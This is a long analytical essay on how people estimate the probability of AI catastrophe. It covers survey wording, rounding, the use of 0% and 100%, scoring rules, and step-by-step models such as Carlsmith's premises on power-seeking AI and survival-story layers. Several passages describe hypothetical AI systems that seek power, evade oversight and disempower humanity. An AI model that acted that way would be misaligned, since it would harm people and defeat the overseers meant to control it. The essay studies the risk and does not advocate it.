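The question's wording suggests an explanation that reflects less badly on respondents. "What probability do you put on human inability to control future advanced AI systems ..." can sound as if the inability is certain and only its consequences are in doubt. Respondents who read it that way were estimating the probability of extinction given that inability, which can be higher than 5% without contradiction.

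Spelling out the alternatives to catastrophe seems to lower the estimate. When the researchers divided 100% among five long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, they gave the worst category 9% on average, compared with about 17% across the three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. In dividing the 100%, they had to leave room for four other outcomes, which the direct questions never mentioned. Their estimate was lower even though the question assumed that such machines will exist and its worst category wasn't limited to extinction and disempowerment, both of which should have raised it.

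Unpacking can also make AI itself seem further away. Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at all *tasks*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others first considered four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last machines could do. They then estimated when machines could take over all *occupations*, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific jobs may account for some of the difference. They also warn that only the first group was told to assume no major disruption to science, and that some of the second group may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines.

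### Deadlines and death tolls

In the researchers' survey, adding "within the next 100 years" to the question about AI advances left the median at 5%. This may be an example of *scope insensitivity*, which means that an answer changes too little when the size of the thing being asked about changes a lot. But a respondent could consistently give the same answer to both versions if they thought AI would either cause extinction within a century or not at all.

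In the tournament's public survey, the median chance of extinction from nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 1% over the eight years to 2030 would reach about 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100. The public's figures make sense only if nearly all the danger before 2050 falls before 2030. Some experts make a cruder version of this mistake. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 researchers gave at least one set of answers in which an AI milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, and Grace and colleagues had to discard those answers.

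The format of a question about deadlines also changes the answer. Half the researchers gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away (about 2057), while the second group's put it 17 years away (about 2040). Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two with equal weight. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 depends a good deal on which of these dates the estimator assumes.

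Forecasters sensibly give higher probabilities to less extreme catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration between people concerned about AI and skeptics asked about both an existential catastrophe and the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The skeptics' median was 0.12% for the existential catastrophe and 1% for the less extreme event. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 32%.

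### A definition that leaves out the feared event

That collaboration had a problem that no answer scale can fix. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that, starting before 2100, either the world economy or the human population would stay below a threshold for at least a million years. The thresholds were $1 trillion a year for the economy and one million people for the population.

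One commenter objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI takeover. They thought AI systems that seized power would probably run a rapidly growing economy and keep some humans alive. The systems might kill billions of people while taking over and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, or they might gain control through trade and negotiation without killing many people. Humanity would have lost its future in both cases, but neither would meet the definition. If this commenter thought the total risk was 40%, they would have to answer 10%.

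The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition, closer to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether this had happened. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse captured enough of the risk, and the concerned group's answers give that view some support. If the group had agreed with the commenter that the definition covered only a quarter of the danger, its median of 20% would imply a total of about 80%. More likely, the group expected takeovers to be deadlier than the commenter did, or answered about catastrophe in general and paid little attention to the million-year clause.

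The institute did ask separately about AI displacing humans as the main force in the world, but that question had the opposite fault. It also covered futures in which people willingly defer to AI advisers, which many would welcome.

### Whether experts are less easily swayed

As of Karger's interview in September 2024, nobody had tried the list of rare events on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be very large, since the public's answers had moved by nearly six orders of magnitude. If the experts' median of 3% fell by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% fell by three, they would be about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000.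 The long disagreement between the two groups would mostly disappear, and almost nobody would cite either number as a reason to worry.

Such a large drop seems unlikely for the superforecasters. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were evidently willing to give very small probabilities. They therefore probably chose 0.38% for 2100 deliberately, and not just because it was the smallest number that came to mind.

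The evidence is weaker for machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. They infer that giving researchers more examples of rare events would be unlikely to reduce the numbers radically. But people who have thought about AI for years may still not have learned to judge probabilities as small as one in 100,000, and they have been exposed to other people's estimates of 5% and 10%.

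Evidence that training improves forecasting doesn't show that it improves estimates of tiny probabilities either. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. But accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is barely affected by differences between tiny probabilities, so people could score very well while being wrong by a factor of a thousand about rare events.

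Researchers can test formats more directly on rare events whose frequencies they already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Among the first few hundred participants, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger cautioned that the pattern might not hold. The full results don't seem to have been published since. Other proposals include having people choose an order of magnitude before a number, and showing them what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would see that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise their answers.

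A format that works for lightning might fail for extinction, where there are no past cases to count. Karger suggested moving from one to the other in steps, for example by asking people to estimate the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. The historical rate still helps with that question, but forecasters also have to judge how much technology will have changed the rate.

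## What is lost when people round, above all to 0% or 100%?

Most people who state a probability as a percentage choose a round number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Forecasters could answer as finely as they liked, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Rounding usually does little harm, but it matters more for p(doom) because many answers lie near 0% or 100%, where a small change in percentage points can change the odds severalfold.

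### Why answers gather on 0, 5, 10 and 50

In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as living to 75. They suggested that people round to simplify communication or because they have only a vague idea of the chance.

A larger analysis, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018), covered 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. When asked for the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years, about 23% of people said exactly 50%, another 15% said 0% or 100%, and only about 1% gave a number that wasn't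 a multiple of five.

Giustinelli and her co-authors propose reading each answer as a range, whose width depends on how the person answered other questions. Someone who answers 5%, 85%, 30% and 60% to four questions about money seems to round to the nearest five near 0% and 100%, and to the nearest ten in the middle. Their 30% then means 25% to 35%, and their 5% means 2.5% to 7.5%. The range for 5% is narrower in percentage points, but its top is three times its bottom.

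The same bunching appears in surveys about AI. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median answers on five long-run effects of advanced AI, from best to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, while the means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. A median is nearly always an answer that somebody gave, so if people answer in round numbers, the median will be round too.

The median of rounded answers can stay the same while opinions change, and then jump. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 40 say less than 5%, 20 say exactly 5% and 40 say 10% or more. If nine people in the first group switch to 10%, the median is still 5%. If two more do the same, it rises to 10%.

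Rounding probably exaggerated the effect of wording in the 2023 survey, where the median rose from 5% to 10% when the question named a failure to control AI. Grace and colleagues report that 51.4% of the 661 people who answered that question said 10% or more, barely enough to put the median at 10%. If ten of those who did had answered slightly below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean answers to the two questions differ by a factor of only 1.2.

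AI Impacts doesn't think an answer of 5% could be a far smaller number rounded up, because a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but changing those would leave the median the same and barely move the mean. This seems right as far as rounding goes. People who write 5% may mean 3% or 7%, so rounding could have shifted the median by a few points, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

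Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, have produced suspiciously many answers of 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that the excess vanished when respondents chose from a scale with the options marked on it. They concluded that some people answer open-ended questions with 50 to mean "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea of the probability.

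The surveys of AI researchers also used blank boxes. If 90 people say 5% and ten write 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 9.5%, although nobody thinks the chance is 50%. One way to find such answers is to ask people directly. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. A survey about p(doom) could easily include the same question.

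### What coarser scales cost forecasters

Words are usually less precise than even rounded numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable.

Friedman and his co-authors tell this story to introduce a test of how much accuracy such vagueness costs. Their forecasts came from 1,832 people who answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a list of phrases such as "very unlikely". The researchers then calculated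 how much the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, got worse on average:

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31% worse | 15% worse | 562% worse |
| 3 bins | 12% worse | 6% worse | 236% worse |
| 7 bins | 2% worse | 0.5% worse | 40% worse |

The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their original errors were small, so even a modest extra error is a large proportional increase. Most of their loss also came from forecasts near 0% or 100%. Rounding to seven bins made their forecasts worse by an average of 86% when they were below about 14% or above 86%, compared with 2% when they were near even odds. The same rounding would change p(doom) estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 14% all to 7%.

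Other forecasters gained much less from precision near 0% and 100%. When Friedman and colleagues switched to the logarithmic score, rounding slightly improved the whole group's most extreme forecasts. Many people who said 1% would evidently have done better to say 7%. This is a reason to distrust very small or very large p(doom)s from people with no forecasting record.

The study can't show how finely anyone can judge p(doom). The average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. The researchers also had to replace forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% to calculate logarithmic scores, so their results can't show whether even a superforecaster can distinguish a chance of 1% from one of 0.01%.

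### Why two points matter more at 97% than at 50%

If a person's p(doom) rises from 50% to 52%, the odds of doom go from 1 to 1.08, which takes hardly any evidence. If it rises from 97% to 99%, their probability of survival falls from 3% to 1% and the odds of doom go from 32 to 99, which takes evidence strong enough to triple the odds.

Rounding to the nearest whole percentage would change the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.38% to 0%, which would remove about 30 million expected deaths from the estimate.

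The logarithmic score can measure the loss from this kind of rounding. Suppose someone believes an event is 95% likely but states a different probability, p. Their expected score is 0.95 ln p + 0.05 ln(1 − p). If they say 99%, for example, it is 0.95 × (−0.010) + 0.05 × (−4.605) = −0.240.

| Stated probability | Expected score | Loss compared with saying 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.215 | 0.017 |
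| 95% | −0.199 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.240 | 0.041 |
| 99.9% | −0.346 | 0.148 |
| 100% | minus infinity | infinite |

The same losses apply to someone who believes 5% and says 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0%. Rounding 5% up to 10% loses less than half as much as lowering it to 1%. A person who believes 52% and says 50% loses only 0.0008.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose estimate is 95% but who says 100% adds 0.0025 to their expected penalty, as much as saying 90% would. A forecaster who has learned from Brier scores therefore has little reason to avoid 0% and 100%.

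### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a prominent pessimist about AI, argued in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) that nobody should assign a probability of 0 or 1. Log-odds are as legitimate a way to express uncertainty as percentages, and on the log-odds scale 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other probability, though percentages make them look close. The distance between two log-odds is the strength of the evidence needed to move between them, so reaching 0 or 1 from any other probability would take infinitely strong evidence.

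Leaving 0 is just as hard, because evidence multiplies odds. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% who sees evidence 1,000 times likelier in worlds headed for doom ends up at about 50%. Someone who started at exactly 0% multiplies zero by 1,000 and stays there. If they then see something they thought could happen only if doom was coming, they would have to divide zero by zero to update their estimate.

Yudkowsky admits that banning 0 and 1 would be awkward for mathematicians, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes are supposed to add up to 1. He answers that no real list of outcomes is complete, since a die, for example, could land on its edge or a meteor could hit it.

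Most statisticians would accept a weaker rule, Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for claims about the world but allows them for logical truths and contradictions. Anyone who gives a contradiction a probability of 0 has to give its denial a probability of 1, and it's hard to see what is wrong with that. Both rules forbid a p(doom) of exactly 0% or 100%, because whether AI kills everyone by 2100 is a question about the world.

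A less technical reply is that ordinary speakers don't mean 100% literally. When people say they are 100% certain that they locked the door, they mean that they are very sure. They would change their minds if they came home and found it open, so their credence is below 1. The shorthand is harmless when everyone understands it and the difference between 99.9% and 100% doesn't matter. With p(doom), such differences usually matter, because people multiply the number by billions of lives or combine it with other people's estimates, and under some methods of averaging a single zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else answered.

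### Who answers exactly zero

Some skilled forecasters do give that answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, between 3% and 6% of the forecasts of human extinction by 2100 were exactly 0%, depending on the cause:

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Exact zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 8 |
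| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 6 |

The answer format probably didn't force these people to round, because the lowest forecast above zero for AI was about one in 100 billion. They may have thought extinction impossible, or thought the chance too small to be worth typing out. The second explanation is more charitable, particularly for the five who gave 0% to extinction from any cause, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

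Superforecasters may have picked up the habit of rounding in earlier tournaments. In the data Friedman and his co-authors used, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. On a question that closes in a few weeks, a forecaster who says 0% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0001 to their expected Brier score.

Zeros are much more common among AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents gave a 0% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, while 48% gave it at least 10%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a zero for the worst one may only mean that they had used up the 100% on outcomes they took more seriously. If they all really meant 0.5%, the mean would rise by only about an eighth of a percentage point, but the survey would no longer suggest that a quarter of the field considers catastrophe impossible.

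### How many digits a p(doom) can bear

Too many digits can also mislead. Lowenthal, the author of a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance in anything "beyond greater conviction". The tournament results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for short-run questions. On average, a superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal probability bins, each nine points wide. Barbara Mellers, a co-author of the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

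Nobody has a calculation precise enough to distinguish a p(doom) of 17.3% from one of 17.4%, so reporting the decimal suggests false precision. The decimal means little even in survey averages. The mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey has a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone, before allowing for question wording or who chose to reply.

Rounding is honest when it removes only precision the person could not defend. If someone's estimate varies between 4% and 7% from week to week, saying "about 5%" loses nothing. But rounding a consistent estimate of 2% to 5% does lose information, and rounding it to 0% loses more.

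For most people, one significant digit is enough if they round whichever is smaller, p(doom) or the survival credence. A p(doom) of 0.38% becomes 0.4%, and one of 96.8%, which leaves a survival credence of 3.2%, becomes 97%. Between 10% and 20%, a second digit is sometimes worth keeping, since 15% is far from both. A person who multiplies several probabilities should round only the result.

People who think the chance is tiny but can't say how tiny can give an upper limit, such as "below 0.1%". This commits them to odds of more than 999 to 1 against catastrophe, without implying that they can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

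## Does splitting the question into steps give a better estimate?

A person who finds "Will AI end humanity?" too large to judge can split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. This is called *decomposition*. The arithmetic is sound, because the probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the same rule covers any number of steps. The answer can still be wrong if people misjudge the steps, or if catastrophe can happen without all of them.

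### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known example while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what power over people would gain them. Each premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

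1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
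6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, but didn't change the published numbers for the premises. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each would double the product.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers to assign probabilities to the premises. Among the 12 whose numbers are public, the overall probability ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, with a median of about 3%. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives their medians. The table compares these medians with the estimates of four of the reviewers: the forecaster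 Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
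| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | no answer | 70% | 98% |
| **Product** | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.00002% |
| **Stated overall** | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer both said 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but thought that badly aligned ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer expected the systems to be built and expected people to learn from early failures in time. If both became certain that APS systems would be built by 2070, the product of Wallace's probabilities would rise to 17%, and the engineer's to only 2.5%. The best argument for splitting the question up is probably that it reveals this difference, which can't be seen from the overall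 numbers.

Splitting the question into steps also shows that Thorstad's tiny number comes mainly from premises 3 and 5. If Thorstad had given both premises 40%, as Carlsmith did, the product would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. Thorstad's other answers are not especially optimistic, except on incentives.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest. Multiplying their first four medians gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. Their main doubt was whether such a disaster would go on to disempower everyone. They also gave only 40% to the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Using his 95% instead would raise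 the product of all their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The multiple stage fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky advised people not to reason this way at all. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%, and he won the nomination.

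One upset can't prove a 2% forecast wrong. The markets had also seen how Trump got through the first four stages, while Silver had to imagine it. But Yudkowsky names three errors behind forecasts like this one, and all three could affect estimates of p(doom).

One error is to estimate the probability of each step as the world looks today, instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or 36.5%. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises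 to 89%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprising event changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen would.

People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% each give 74%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get a p(doom) higher than 26% from six steps, whatever the evidence. With twelve steps the limit falls to 7%, so a person who wants a low number can get one by listing more steps.

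This reluctance can't explain much of Carlsmith's 5%, though. Premises 3 and 5, at 40% each, lower the product most, and setting the other four to 95% would raise it only to 13%. Carlsmith gave reasons for both figures. On premise 3, for instance, he expected ordinary testing to expose many badly aligned systems before deployment. To justify a much higher total, critics need to show that these reasons are weak.

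Finally, a list of steps leaves out routes to catastrophe that skip one of them. Carlsmith concedes that this makes the product a lower bound. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or simpler systems might seek power. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% in futures where premise 2 fails, that would add 65% × 20% × 10%, or 1.3 percentage points, about the size of the correction he suggests.

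Carlsmith's argument also deliberately excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, partly because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's route and a 35% to 40% chance of AI catastrophe by any route.

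### Are direct estimates any better?

Carlsmith had anticipated most of this criticism. To check his estimate, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. The result was also unstable, ranging from about 1% with optimistic numbers for every premise to about 40% with pessimistic ones. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

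His better reply is that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is more accurate. A single overall number can hide how many things have to happen. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that for some pairs of events, 80% or more of people's judgments rate both events happening as more likely than one of them happening, though this mistake is very rare for other pairs.

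Direct estimates can be too high or too low. In a 1974 passage reprinted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Both errors come from anchoring on the probability of a single event. So people will tend to guess too high if they picture AI catastrophe as a series of events that must all happen, and too low if they picture many separate dangers.

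Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, defended the method. Yudkowsky had singled out his estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious case. Kaufman said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. This seems a fair request, since Silver's forecast is only one memorable failure and a critic could find equally memorable failures of direct guessing.

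People can estimate the probability both step by step and as a whole, then compare the results. The probabilities Kokotajlo gave his premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Either some of the probabilities he gave the steps were too low, or his overall estimate included routes to catastrophe that the premises omit. He had worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted the steps less than his overall estimate.

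The superforecasters' overall median of 1% was also five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. The multiple-stage fallacy might explain the gap, but so might multiplying medians, which can produce a gap even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps as 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. Their own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%.

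### When everything has to go right

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short reference entry, calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all six conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several failures is enough to cause catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the main advocate of the disjunctive view.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" and put the probability at about 77%. He gave 85% to the arrival of APS systems, 95% to alignment being hard in Carlsmith's sense, and 95% to catastrophe given both. Carlsmith's compressed version uses the same three steps, so the number of steps can't explain why Soares's answer is about 17 times higher. The gap comes from their different views about the world. Soares expected governments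 and companies to respond so incompetently that even a moderately difficult alignment problem would defeat them. He also thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a huge disaster but still weak enough for people to stop.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that survival requires a strategy for deploying AI that prevents others from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and an organization that functions well enough to carry out the plan. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous, so humanity would not have to be unlucky to end up in one.

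*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing requirements for survival can inflate p(doom), just as listing requirements for doom can shrink it. If survival has three requirements and we give each a noncommittal 50%, p(doom) is 87.5%, and with ten requirements it is 99.9%.

Failing to condition on earlier steps also has the opposite effect here, making p(doom) too high. A world competent enough to solve alignment is probably also better than average at running organizations. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that each of the three requirements has a 90% chance of being met in a competent world and a 10% chance in an incompetent one. The same calculation as in the earlier example gives a 36.5% probability of survival, so p(doom) is 63.5%. Treating the requirements as independent would give 87.5%.

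A perfectly consistent person would reach the same estimate whether the steps described how catastrophe happens or how it is avoided. Carlsmith restated his six premises as ways of avoiding catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it, as his original 5% estimate required. But most people aren't that consistent, and the direction affects what they forget. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland worries that Carlsmith's original version directs attention to avoiding a particular disaster, when humanity needs to reach a situation in which disaster is extremely unlikely. If so, readers may stop looking for dangers once they have found a reason why one premise could fail.

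### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their model a single success is enough. They describe four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
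- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Doom happens only if all four layers fail. Its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, p(doom) is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Between these last two cases, the chance of doom differs by a factor of 6,561, while the chance of survival, 34% versus 99.99%, differs by a factor of only about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the factor for survival.

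The 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5% mostly by coincidence. The 50% probabilities are illustrative, and the model covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate covers the decades to 2070. The model's definition of doom includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI systems merely holding political power.

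The philosophers defend a minimum p(doom) of about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. Keeping p(doom) below 5% then requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They think that much confidence is hard to justify, given the problems they find with each layer. An optimist can reject the argument by giving the plateaus more than an 80% chance, but then has to explain what would hold AI back for thousands of years.

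Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that in most debates people assume humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong, whereas this model starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and is used to ask what could prevent it. Futures that nobody listed therefore count as survival in Carlsmith's product and as doom in the survival-story product.

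If each of four steps has a 50% chance of success, p(doom) is 6.25% when one success is enough, as in Cappelen and colleagues' model, and 93.75% when all four are necessary, as in Soares's. The two models are easier to reconcile than this gap suggests, because a single layer in the first may depend on many things going right. Oversight, for example, would have to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument without the numbers, and conclude that oversight is unlikely to save humanity in the long run.

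### Layers that fail together, and layers nobody has thought of

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone who knows nothing about the four layers and gives each of them 50%. People will probably need AI to oversee powerful AI, and that works only if the AI doing the overseeing is aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of doom becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

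A ban on research into powerful AI could also count as a crude kind of oversight, but it too is unavailable if the cultural plateau has failed. If the three kinds of oversight are equally likely and only one remains, the chance that oversight succeeds drops to a third of 50%, or 16.7%. The probability of doom is then 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues defined each 50% as the chance of success given that the earlier layers have failed. Anyone who imagined those failures before choosing 50% has already taken Grossi's point into account, so applying his correction would count it twice. The correction is for people who chose 50% because they had no idea, which is another case of Yudkowsky's first error. Even if oversight were certain to fail, the correction would only double p(doom), to 12.5%.

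Grossi's other argument lowers the estimate, and has no such limit. There may be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If they form a fifth layer with a 50% chance of success, p(doom) halves to 3.1%. If that layer turns out to consist of four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance, p(doom) falls to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that no particular number or range is justified for the unknown layer, and so probably none is justified for doom either.

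The fall from 3.1% to 0.4% depends on giving each new story its own 50% chance of working. Someone who gave a 50% chance that at least one unknown story would work, and then learned only that there were four, should give each about 16%, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. The total would stay at 3.1%. Grossi is right that nobody can calculate the 50%, but people can have reasons to think it too high or too low.

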